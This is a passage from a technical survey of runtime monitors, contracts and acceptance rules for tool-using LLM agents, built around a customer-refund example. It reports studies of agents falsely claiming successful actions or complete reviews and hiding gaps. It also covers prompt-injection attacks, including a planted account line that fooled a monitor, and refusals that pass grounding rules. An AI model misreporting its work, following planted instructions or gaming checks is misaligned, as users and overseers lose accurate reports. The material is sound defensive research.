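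For C2, this means that exact online checking misses nothing that an end-of-run check would find. The result does not extend to C3, which can fail at the end after being ACTIVE at every step, or to the next-action rule, for the reason given above. Developers who rely only on the check before each call therefore need to know which of their rules are safety properties. In a live benchmark, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks that were correctly blocked from 32 to 98 percent, mostly with rules that a monitor can decide before the call.

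### Looking for a compliant continuation

ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so two contracts can each appear satisfiable when no continuation of the run satisfies both. Suppose C3 is in force and a second contract forbids all emails because the customer has opted out. After an approved refund, C3 is currently violated and the ban is currently satisfied. Neither verdict is a reason to block, even though the run can no longer satisfy both contracts.

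ContrAgent tests its contract library for conflicts in advance by looking for a run that meets all the assumptions and guarantees together. A run without any refund satisfies both C3 and the ban, so the test misses the conflict, which arises only after a refund.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with Agent-C, which translates the whole specification and the trace, including the proposed call, into first-order logic. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then determines whether any continuation of the trace satisfies all the rules together. In the opt-out example no continuation does, so Agent-C rejects the refund before the money moves.

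Its rule language can also match values between calls. C2 and a version of C3 could read:

```
Before(refund(order=o1), True,
       a:request_approval(order=o2),
       o1 == o2 && output(a) == "approved")

After(refund(order=o1), True,
      send_confirmation(order=o2), o1 == o2)
```

The first rule requires an approval for the same order. The second differs slightly from C3 because "After" can use only the arguments of the two calls, not their results. A failed refund therefore also requires a confirmation, and a failed attempt to send one satisfies that requirement.

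Agent-C also lets rules query the application's database through functions that the tool's developers supply. One example rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply even though its prompt contained the policy, whereas Agent-C blocked the call and the agent referred the customer to a human. The guarantee holds only if no other process changes the database between the check and the call.

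Agent-C runs the check while the model is generating its output. With an open-weight model, it generates the tool name and then the arguments, and consults the solver once the call is complete. If the solver finds no compliant continuation, Agent-C deletes the call and the model generates another from that point. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole reply and prompts again. In both cases the call proceeds only if the solver finds a solution, so an inconclusive result blocks it.

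When the model writes a reply instead of a tool call, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. If the trace can end there without a violation, the run ends safely. If a confirmation is still outstanding, the run ends with an error. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends safely complies with the specification. Their proof does not cover runs that end with an error, so a strict pipeline would have to withhold those responses.

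On tau-bench, Agent-C raised compliance with the tool-use policies from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. Given the proof, 100 percent is expected as long as the rules capture the policy, so the effect on completed tasks is more informative. Stricter control did not reduce usefulness, at least on these tasks. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5.

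A compliant continuation is only a logical possibility, though. The solver may find that sending a confirmation email would complete the run even if the email service is down. Likewise, ContrAgent's verdict "currently violated" means that success is still possible, not that it is likely.

### Adding data and time

The operators of LTL and LTLf constrain order but not elapsed time, as *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) points out. Metric temporal logic adds time limits. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) also adds variables for data such as order numbers. In this logic, C2 can require an approval for the same order within the past 24 hours:

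always, for every order *o*: *refund*(*o*) → once within 24 hours *approved*(*o*)

The "once" operator refers only to past events, so the monitor can check the rule when the agent proposes the refund. The monitor can therefore block a refund that breaks this time limit, whereas a deadline for a future email can't be checked before the action it concerns. Some versions of the logic can also compute totals and averages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a limit on a false-positive rate over a rolling window needs such arithmetic, which plain temporal logic lacks.

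In the November 2026 workshop paper *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested how much this helps on recorded agent runs. They fed the records to MonPoly, an existing MFOTL monitor, without running any agent. They wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and controlling devices.

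| Recorded runs | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a test of planted instructions | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Attack chains in STAC, built from calls that look harmless one by one | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

Three other monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so a software error probably didn't cause this result. But a 29 percent false-alarm rate on harmless runs is far too high for automatic blocking, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for selecting runs for human review. A rule fired before the last harmful call in 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7 percent.

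The false alarms occurred mainly because AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so every risky action violated its rule. A list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts. The figures therefore provide evidence about sorting actions by type but little about the value of temporal logic.

In the banking tasks, a more specific rule made better use of the history by flagging a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. It raised false alarms on 24 percent of harmless runs, compared with 44 percent for the general rule on moving money, but it also detected fewer successful attacks, 70 percent compared with 79.2 percent. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 runs. Over 700 harmless banking runs across many models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not have added any, because it fires only where the general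 rule also fires.

This rule relies on the trace, and an attacker can write to parts of it. The researchers added a single line to the material the agent had read, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker's account. The monitor then accepted 94 percent of the transfers it had previously flagged. They fixed the rule so that it accepts a recipient only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool itself could still defeat the rule.

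The predicates also need care. In an early version of the study, the formulas were correct, but the monitor recognised approvals by fragments of tool names, including "ack" for "acknowledge". That fragment also matched "slack", so inviting someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and stopped every later rule in the run from firing. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to about 70 percent.

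None of the three attack benchmarks in the study records real timestamps, so the researchers tested time limits on logs they wrote themselves. With a 24-hour limit on exporting data after consent, MonPoly correctly allowed an export at 12 hours and flagged one at 48 hours. The test shows that the logic can express the rule, but it doesn't measure how often real agents would break it.

AgentDojo gives the agent one user message at the start, so the user cannot approve anything the agent proposes later, and better logging alone would not supply the missing approvals. In tau-bench, where the user and agent converse, 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's explicit permission before the agent changes any data. C2 could be tested properly on such runs, but tau-bench has no labelled attacks, so detection could not be measured.

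## Checking the final response against the trace

A run can follow every rule about order and still end with a false answer. C1, C2 and C3 govern the agent's actions, and none of them applies to the text that reaches the customer. Four kinds of check do apply to it, and a response can pass any one of them while failing another:

| Kind of check | What it tests | On the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Structure, forbidden content, working links | The response contains no internal ticket codes |
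| Support | Whether factual claims rest on the trace | C4: 38.00 and 4417 appear in a tool result |
| Claimed actions | Whether the agent did what it reports | C5: the refund call returned success |
| Completeness | Whether the response covers the whole request or admits a gap | The response deals with every item the customer reported |

### Form

Form checks need little more than the response itself. In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) built form checks into an agent that writes investment briefings on Korean companies. Leakage checks block internal identifiers, raw trace records and diagnostic text. Link checks require each cited source to resolve to a known address or a documented fallback. Language checks enforce the order of the sections and block advice to buy or sell. If a model's answer is invalid, ordinary code generates a replacement from templates.

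To test the validators, Ahn and Kim broke one valid scenario in seven ways, for instance by leaking trace data or removing source links. Each fault triggered only the validator meant to catch it. With three different models writing the answers, the checks on leakage, links and investment advice passed in all 270 runs. But 72 of those runs failed the full contract, for example because the answer lacked a required section or a source reference.

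When the checks were removed and the same rules were left in the prompt, 30 of 120 runs with Claude Sonnet 4 produced answers that gave forbidden advice or leaked internal data. All 30 came from requests written to provoke this, and the 90 ordinary runs had no violations. With the checks in place, no violation got through. A separate filter that could only pass, redact or refuse an answer also stopped the violations, but left the user without a useful answer in 32 runs.

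The study measured whether answers met the contract but did not check whether their claims were correct. A well-structured response with working links would pass every check on leakage, links and language even if it gave the wrong refund amount.

### Support for factual claims

Paduraru and colleagues begin by splitting the response into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could verify separately. They link each claim *cⱼ* to evidence *eⱼ* in the trace, such as a tool result or a database row. The function support(*cⱼ*, *eⱼ*) is 1 if the evidence justifies the claim and 0 if not. For a response with *J* claims, the unsupported-claim rate is:

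H_rate = (number of claims with support = 0) / *J*

An unsupported claim does more damage if the agent also acts on it. The propagation rate therefore counts only the unsupported claims that later steps use:

H_prop = (number of claims with support = 0 and use = 1) / *J*

Suppose the response to the customer makes five claims: order 4417 cost 38 dollars, the agent refunded that amount, it sent a confirmation email, the order was within the return period, and the money will arrive in three days. Tool results support the first three claims, but nothing in the trace supports the last two, so H_rate is 2/5 = 0.4. If the agent had already relied on the return-period claim in its approval request, H_prop is 1/5 = 0.2.

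The rates depend on how finely the program splits the text. If it treats the order number as a separate claim, the same response has six claims and H_rate falls to 0.33. The rates are therefore best for comparing versions of a pipeline that use the same splitter. A strict contract can largely avoid this dependence by requiring zero unsupported claims.

The check needs a rule for when the trace supports a claim. Paduraru and colleagues allow an exact match, a test of whether the claim follows logically from the evidence, or an LLM judge with narrow instructions. They report no experiment comparing the three.

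C4 uses exact matching, and so does the grounding rule in AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez. For a final answer *a* and a trace *τ*, the rule is:

for every entity *e* in ent(*a*): *e* ∈ out(*τ*)

Here ent(*a*) is the set of names, file paths and similar items in the answer, and out(*τ*) is the set of such items in the tool outputs. The program uses text patterns and a code parser to extract them, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

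Elkoussy and Perez tested the rule on questions about code. For each of 16 Python repositories they generated ten questions asking where a certain function or class is defined. Three models answered them with tools for listing directories and reading files. A default prompt left the method open, while a strict prompt told the model to answer only from evidence it had retrieved or else refuse. This gave 1,917 valid traces, which divide as follows:

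| Model | Prompt | Grounded, correct | Grounded, wrong | Ungrounded, correct | Ungrounded, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Default | 3.4% | 48.4% | 7.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 4.1% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Default | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 0.3% | 3.4% | 59.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Default | 0.0% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
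| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 3.4% | 9.7% | 44.7% | 42.2% |

The two larger models were right about half the time, but almost none of their correct answers satisfied the rule. Elkoussy and Perez attribute this to recall from training data. Recall is probably part of the explanation, but the program counts only the contents of opened files as evidence, so an answer is also ungrounded if the agent named a path it had seen only in a directory listing. Many runs answered from the listing alone, so the figures mix recall with guesses based on file names, and in both cases the agent had not seen the definition it was asked to find.

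The strict prompt raised the share of grounded answers for every model, but for the larger ones most of the increase came from refusals. "I don't know" passes the rule because it names no entity. Under the strict prompt, refusals made up 91.7 percent of the grounded answers from Qwen3.5-397B and 71.4 percent of those from Gemma. A pipeline that uses such a rule should count refusals separately, because otherwise a model that refuses every question will appear perfectly grounded.

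Wrong answers can also pass. Qwen3.5-9B often opened a plausible file, did not find the function there and named the file anyway. The rule accepted these answers because the path was in the trace. An LLM judge that read the question, the trace and the answer accepted 6.4 percent of all answers, compared with 20.9 percent for the rule. The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6 percent of the traces, but mainly because both rejected most of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.09.

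The rule also fails an answer if any entity it mentions is missing from the files the agent read. In one run, the answer mentioned 76 entities and failed because 23 of them did not appear in those files, although the other 53 did. Longer answers therefore have more chances to fail, so training a model on the rule's verdicts can encourage shorter answers.

### Truth of claimed actions

Suppose the refund tool returns an error at step 4, but the agent still writes that it has refunded $38.00 for order 4417. C4 passes because both figures appear in the order lookup at step 2. C1 and C2 pass because the amount was within the limit and the approval came first. C3 requires an email only after a successful refund, so it does not apply here. Only C5 fails, because the trace contains no successful refund.

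C5 is harder to automate than C4. A simple pattern can find the figures that C4 checks, but for C5 a program has to recognise that "you'll see the money on your card soon" claims a refund. It also needs a definition of success for each tool, because a payment service, for example, may accept the request normally and report the failure deep inside its reply.

False claims of this kind are common among failed runs. Of the 9,876 tau2-bench runs that Advani studied, 1,730 failed, and 616 of those were false successes. That is 36 percent of the failures and about 6 percent of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

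The much lower rate in telecom, 3 percent of failures, suggests that false claims are rarer when the user can check the result. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only such domain and had just 15 false successes.

AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and music, allows a cleaner measurement because no one has to interpret a closing message. The agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and automated tests then check the state of the apps. The agent had recorded "success" in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status.

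That figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2023 or 2024. Advani also counted only the two agent designs that sometimes report failure. The other two always recorded success when they finished, so their status carried no information.

Advani then tested whether LLM judges could detect false successes. Each judge gave every run a suspicion score, and Advani evaluated the scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen run from the comparison group. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

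| | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs studied | 1,730 | 1,879 |
| Share that were false successes | 35.6% | 75.8% |
| Best LLM judge (AUROC) | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Simple classifier (AUROC) | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On tau2-bench, five judge models with five kinds of prompt never scored above 0.64 at separating false successes from real ones, and giving them the full task specification did not help. They tended to rate runs higher when the language was confident. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with assertive closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that ended in an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened in the run. On AppWorld, which has no closing messages, the judges instead treated long sequences of calls as a sign of success.

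The simple classifiers count words or tool calls and learn from labelled examples. On AppWorld, for instance, a run is suspicious if it reads a lot of data but changes nothing before reporting success. If reviewers looked at the most suspicious 10 percent of tau2-bench runs, they would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent using the best judge. But half of the flagged runs would be false alarms, so an automatic gate at that setting would withhold one good response for every false success it stopped.

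The classifiers also depend on the vocabulary of the domain they were trained on. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.69 or lower. They estimate whether a response resembles earlier false claims but, unlike C5, do not check whether the refund went through. They are still useful for choosing runs to review.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that LLM judges' results depend heavily on what they read and which faults they are looking for. The test used a simulated refund desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, such as a refund without an eligibility check. When the fault left the reply unchanged, a 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the fault type. It flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so it was not detecting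 these faults.

When the same model was given the whole trace and told to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the reply, where it noticed only 18 percent of invented promises to the customer. The faults were artificial and the model was small, and an even smaller model flagged every correct run. Still, a judge that does well on the steps of a run needs to be tested separately on the claims in the final response.

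Robot agents make similar mistakes with images. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1 percent of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9 percent, mostly without looking again. A fresh judge, given only the final images the agents already had, recognised 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's, so the agents often had the evidence and did not use it. Telling agents about failed individual actions lowered the share of failed episodes that ended with a completion claim only from 87.5 to 81.2 percent.

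*CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, found lower rates, with false claims in 15 to 34 percent of failed attempts across three agent configurations. Its agents end an attempt by filling in an explicit field for success or failure, which may reduce false claims, but the different tasks could also explain the lower rates. The benchmark counts missing claims separately, because an agent that hits its time limit before reporting anything has claimed neither success nor failure.

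A checker that never receives the agent's account can't be swayed by it. In *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, a separate checker starts when the agent tries to finish. It gets the original task and access to the machine, but none of the agent's messages. It must find the file or calendar entry that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If it finds a gap, the agent goes back to work, up to three times. Unlike C5, this check can catch a tool that reports success without saving anything.

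### Completeness

A response can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. If the customer reported two damaged orders and the agent refunded only one, a truthful report of that refund passes both C4 and C5. A completeness check needs a list of what the user asked for to compare with the trace and the response.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a case where it is easy to list the files an agent did not touch. They asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files, such as a payments service before its release. All the files fitted within each model's context window. Code counted a file as touched if the agent had received at least one line that appears only in that file, and an LLM judge compared the response with the list of untouched files.

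Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agents explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In another 27.5 percent they did not mention the gap, and in only a fifth did they disclose it. The combined share of false claims and omissions ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for one version of GPT-5.6, so the problem that Advani found persists in newer models.

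Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 percent for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

Delegating parts of the review to subagents did not make the reports more honest. In a separate experiment that required six models to delegate, more runs covered every file, but 83 to 100 percent of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, hid the gap.

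These rates apply to demanding reviews and come from only five scenarios. The researchers made the scenarios large and scattered the evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. The check itself is easy to copy. A contract can require that the trace contain text from every listed file or that the response name the files it left out. Requests such as "sort out my orders" are harder to check because someone must first turn them into a list, which may be incomplete.

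### Requiring evidence before a conclusion

All the checks so far examine a response that the agent has already written in its own words. An alternative is to make the agent submit its evidence in a fixed format, so that a program does not have to interpret prose. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls one such design Evidence-Carrying Termination. The agent may finish only by submitting a certificate, in which each claim has four parts:

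(slot, value, evidence, transform)

A slot is a piece of information that the task requires, and the transform is the calculation that leads from the evidence to the value. For the refund, one claim could be (refunded amount, 38.00, receipt of step 4, copy unchanged). A developer lists the required slots in advance, and the agent can't change them. Separate code turns the tool results into receipts and stores them in a ledger. The verifier then tests the following:

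1. The certificate belongs to this task and this exact ledger.
2. It fills every required slot and adds no forbidden ones.
3. Each cited receipt exists, comes from a successful call, and concerns the right item and dates.
4. The transform is allowed, and repeating it on the receipts gives the claimed value.

If any test fails, the agent has to continue. A claim that the refund succeeded would fail because the receipt for step 4 records an error. Citing the order lookup instead would also fail, since that receipt shows a price, not a refund. The design tests support, claimed actions and completeness together. It covers only the claims in the certificate, so any free text around them would need its own check.

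Liu first tested the verifier on 288 snapshots of faulty runs, made by applying eight kinds of fault to 36 synthetic tasks. It accepted all 36 correct runs and none of the faulty ones. An LLM critic that read the full trace accepted 56 faulty runs and rejected half of the correct ones. The main comparison was with the completion rules of an existing agent, which accepted 252 of the 288 faulty runs. Those rules are a weak baseline, because a policy that relies only on the agent's completion signal also accepted 252.

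In a second test, the agents could keep working after a rejection. Among runs that started from unfinished work, none of the 66 using Evidence-Carrying Termination ended too early, compared with 40 of 66 under the existing controller. The stricter control didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Across runs that started from either finished or unfinished work, 97 of 132 ended with a supported answer, compared with 92 under the existing controller. Evidence-Carrying Termination used about 0.9 more decision turns and 4,650 more tokens per run.

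Most of Liu's faults correspond to tests the verifier performs, which favours the verifier. Three new kinds of fault also produced no early endings, but in only 18 runs. The guarantee also depends on the list of slots and on the code that writes the ledger. If a developer forgets a slot, or a tool falsely reports success, the certificate can be valid even though the answer is wrong.

Liu's contracts specify what a complete answer must contain. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers tasks with several possible conclusions, some stronger than others, and several ways to justify each. In its example, a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability if the report has a description and either (1) a severity rating and a reviewed advisory or (2) a link to a published advisory. Each sufficient combination of checks is an evidence route. If the advisory turns out not to have been reviewed,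 an agent could wrongly accept the report or give up without trying the link.

PRIME fixes the routes before any checking starts, so no one can adjust the requirements to fit the evidence. A program separate from the agent records each result in a ledger *z*. It permits a conclusion *c* only if the ledger completes a route to *c* or to a stronger conclusion:

Auth(*z*) = {*c* : some *d* at least as strong as *c* has a route that holds in *z*}

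The program also identifies which open route to the strongest conclusion needs the fewest further checks and reports it to the agent. If the agent stops early, the program can run the remaining checks itself. It writes the final answer from fixed templates, so the model cannot add an unsupported sentence.

Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records, mainly with the model Qwen2.5-32B. The score is out of 100 and gives credit for stronger conclusions only if the records support them:

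| Setup | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the requirements | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Agent with the requirements and its own ledger | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| PRIME, refusal only | 0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME with guidance | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME with guidance and automatic completion | 0% | 59.2 |

Giving the agent more information doubled the rate of unjustified conclusions, at least partly because the agent reached a conclusion much more often. Refusal alone removed these conclusions but scored lower than the informed agent without a gate. Adding the guidance and the automatic checks raised the score above that agent's. The highest possible score on these tasks was 59.2.

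Khosravi and Huo point out that the zeros follow from the benchmark's design, because the routes were also the standard for scoring and the checks always returned the true value. They also prove that, in general, the chance of an unjustified conclusion is at most the chance that the rules are wrong plus the chance that a recorded check result is wrong. Two other tests in the study give an idea of how large these errors are.

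When a model had to judge evidence in free text, PRIME reported an unjustified conclusion on 4.6 percent of 240 tasks, about the same as the 4.2 percent for the informed agent without a gate. Requiring a second, agreeing judgment cut the rate to 0.8 percent, but it added about 1.2 model calls per task and slightly lowered the score.

In the other test, a model wrote the rules from a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. With these rules and automatic completion, PRIME reached stronger conclusions than an independent tracker for 3.2 percent of 600 trials, mainly because the rules omitted the deadline extensions that the regulation grants to trials with certain filings. The agent without a gate made no such errors on the same trials, but it usually reached weaker conclusions and scored 31.2, compared with PRIME's 47.7.

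## The rule for accepting a final response

By the end of a run, the monitor has a verdict on every contract it checked. The acceptance rule determines from these verdicts whether the pipeline delivers the final response or withholds it.

### The strict rule

Let *τ* be the finished trace. A strict pipeline uses this rule:

Accept(*τ*) = 1 if and only if *c*(*τ*) = 1 for every applicable trace contract *c* and every applicable end-of-run check *c*

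One violation is enough to withhold the response, no matter how many other contracts hold.

The rule comes from Paduraru and colleagues, who state it in words as part of a requirement about faults, such as a service that times out or returns stale data. They call the requirement containment. For every fault at step *t*, three things must be true:

- The trace records a detection at some step *t′*, at most *w* steps after *t*.
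- A mitigation, such as a retry or a referral to a human, follows at most *w′* steps after *t′*.
- The final response satisfies all relevant contracts, including every trace contract and every end-of-run check that applies to it.

Suppose the refund tool times out at step 4. The agent detects the timeout, checks with the payment service whether the money moved, and retries only if it did not. These steps cover detection and mitigation. But if the agent then reports a refund of $83 instead of $38, C4 fails and the pipeline has not contained the fault.

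Passing every contract is not enough to accept a response either. If the order lookup returns an outdated total of 48 dollars from a cache, the agent can refund 48 dollars and report the refund accurately. All five contracts hold because none of them tests whether the lookup result is correct, so the pipeline does not detect the fault.

Paduraru and colleagues propose measuring the containment rate, the share of injected faults that meet all three conditions. This works in tests, where engineers inject the faults and know when they occurred. In live service, the pipeline can apply the requirement only to faults it observes, so the stale total would never be counted.

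### Attempts that the monitor blocked

Paduraru and colleagues also give a formula for a failed run, under which a run fails if at least one trace contract returns 0. Since they class checks on the final response as step contracts, an agent's false claim of a refund does not make the run fail under this formula. The acceptance rule covers this case because it includes the end-of-run checks, but it still leaves out ordinary step contracts such as C1.

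A designer therefore has to decide how a violated step contract affects whether the final response is accepted. Suppose the agent proposes a 50-dollar refund on the 38-dollar order, the monitor blocks it, and the agent then refunds 38 dollars. The trace contains a violation of C1, but no wrong payment. If the pipeline rejected every run with a recorded violation, it would withhold a good response. Ignoring step contracts would let this response through, but the pipeline would then also accept a run in which the monitor only logged the 50-dollar refund and didn't block it.

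A reasonable solution is to count only actions that took effect:

for every step whose action took effect, every hard step contract holds

This is a trace contract, so the acceptance rule can stay as it is. Xiao and colleagues' monitor already handles ordering rules this way, by removing a rejected call from the trace it evaluates.

Attempts may be worth counting too. An agent that tries to send money to an unknown account may be following instructions planted in an email, in which case its other steps and its final response are also suspect. A designer can allow for this with a trace contract that limits the number of blocked attempts or forbids even one attempt at certain actions. Either way, the full record should keep the attempt so that engineers can find it later.

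### Which contracts apply

A contract applies to a run if its trigger fired or its assumption held. Four situations need a decision in advance:

| Situation | Refund example | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger never fired | The agent made no refund, so it owes no email | The contract holds |
| The assumption failed | The policy service returned invalid authorization data | The agent is not at fault, but the pipeline handles the failure as a fault |
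| The checker crashed | The code for C5 could not parse the response | No pass, so no delivery |
| The agent broke a soft contract | The reply is too long | Record it and deliver |

A contract whose trigger never fired holds automatically, as C3 does in a run without refunds. An agent can therefore pass by doing nothing, as refusals pass AgentLTL's grounding rule. The reply "I can't help with that" satisfies all five contracts. Paduraru and colleagues accordingly report contract failures and task failures separately. To withhold empty answers, a pipeline needs a contract that requires some positive result.

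When the program tests the trigger also matters. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) built a checker for a car's voice assistant. Under one of its rules, when the air conditioning goes on, the assistant must close every window that is open more than 20 percent. The rule becomes active once the assistant has used the air-conditioning tool or proposes to use it. The checker applies the rule to the state that the proposed actions would produce. If the four windows are open 25, 100, 0 and 10 percent, the assistant has to close two of them, but if the same draft would also open all the windows to 50 percent, it has to close all four.

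In ContrAgent, the system of Xiao and colleagues, a contract becomes IDLE if an assumption fails, but ends as satisfied if its trigger never fires. ContrAgent combines the contracts by ranking their values from lowest to highest as FAIL, ACTIVE, IDLE and computing two results. The agent's result is the lowest value of any contract, so a single FAIL makes it FAIL. The environment's result is the highest value, so it is IDLE if any assumption failed.

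A response may be unsafe to deliver even when the agent is not at fault. If the policy service sent invalid data and the agent issued a refund based on it, the agent did what it should, but the refund may still be wrong. During a run, ContrAgent can reject an event if either the assumption check or the agent's own check fails. At the end of the run, a pipeline that checked only the agent's result would deliver the response. Treating the failed assumption as a fault prevents this, because under the containment requirement the fault must be detected and mitigated before delivery.

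Published systems handle a checker that returns no verdict in opposite ways. Liu's verifier fails closed, so any internal error sends the agent back to work. The checker of Bouchekir and colleagues fails open. It runs 25 deterministic tests on each draft and ignores any test that hits an internal error, so that a defective test cannot block a good draft. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how agents hand requirements to one another, also counts an unreadable verdict from its LLM checker as "no flag", to imitate a monitor that produced no verdict.

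Failing open makes sense for a driver who is waiting for an answer, especially if other tests overlap with the broken one. It is incompatible with the strict rule, under which the pipeline needs a recorded pass from every applicable contract. If the monitor cannot determine whether a contract's trigger fired, the contract should count as applicable. The disruption from failing closed depends on how often checkers break, and some rarely do. In Liu's main test, one of 324 calls to an LLM critic failed permanently, and it counted as a rejection.

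The car assistant departs from the strict rule in another way. If a revised draft still breaks a hard rule after the allowed number of rounds, the model revises it once more, and the published algorithm releases the result without checking it again. The system completed 16 of 30 hidden tasks (53.3 percent) in all three attempts, compared with 15 (50 percent) for the organizers' baseline. The test did not vary how the system treats crashes or leftover violations.

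**Soft contracts.** The acceptance rule needs a list of the contracts that can block delivery. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a method for checking completed agent work, labels an obligation "must" if the task makes acceptance depend on it and "should" otherwise. If a challenge to a claim still stands after a fixed number of rounds, the claim stays UNVERIFIED. Bouchekir and colleagues let an LLM discard uncertain findings but never hard ones, so a bad judgment by the LLM can hide advice but cannot remove a finding that blocks delivery.

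One contract in the wrong category can make the strict rule useless. Xiao and colleagues gave recorded tau2-bench runs a joint score, which counts a task only if all four attempts reach the right outcome without breaking any contract. Claude 3.7, a model from 2025, reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the domain, but its joint score was zero in all three domains. The main cause was a contract that forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Between 97 and 99 percent of the model's otherwise successful runs broke it. Without that contract, the joint scores were 59, 26 and 19 percent. The policies do forbid this behaviour, but few companies would withhold a correct refund message because of it.

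### Four refund runs

The effect of the strict rule is easiest to see on runs whose final responses are identical. In each of the following runs, the agent looks up order 4417 and ends by writing that it has refunded $38.00 for that order:

- **Compliant:** approval, successful refund, confirmation email.
- **Refund before approval:** successful refund, approval, confirmation email.
- **Failed refund:** approval, then an error from the refund tool, and no email.
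- **Missing email:** approval, successful refund, and no email.

| Run | C1: amount | C2: approval first | C3: email | C4: figures | C5: claimed actions | Strict rule | Checker that reads only the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Deliver | Accept |
| Refund before approval | Holds | Violated | Holds | Holds | Holds | Withhold | Accept |
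| Failed refund | Holds | Holds | Not triggered | Holds | Violated | Withhold | Accept |
| Missing email | Holds | Holds | Violated | Holds | Holds | Withhold | Accept |

A checker that reads only the request and the response receives the same text for all four runs. A deterministic checker must either accept all four, which gives three false accepts, or reject all four, which gives one false reject. An LLM judge's verdict may vary from call to call, but it is equally likely to accept each run. A better judge would not help, because the missing information is in the trace. An outcome check would detect that the failed refund never happened, but it would accept the run that made the refund before approval.

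The strict rule delivers only the compliant response. Each bad run violates exactly one contract, so removing C2, C3 or C5 would let one of them through. In practice, checks often overlap. Liu removed the verifier's tests one at a time and counted how many of 36 matching faults then got through. Removing the test for required slots let all 36 through, as did removing the test that recalculates each value. Removing the test that every cited receipt exists let none through, because other tests caught the forged references. Liu adds that this does not make the test unnecessary, because other faults might get past the remaining tests.

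Withholding the response does not undo the refund made before approval, which only the check before the call could have prevented.

### TraceGrant's ledger and gate

Because C1 to C5 mostly forbid things, an agent can satisfy them by refusing to act. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a security system that instead starts from a list of what the agent must accomplish. The system is designed mainly to defend against planted instructions, but its last stage is an acceptance rule.

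Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a contract with four parts:

| Part | What it fixes | On the refund |
|---|---|---|
| MAY | Permitted tools, targets and number of calls | One refund on order 4417 |
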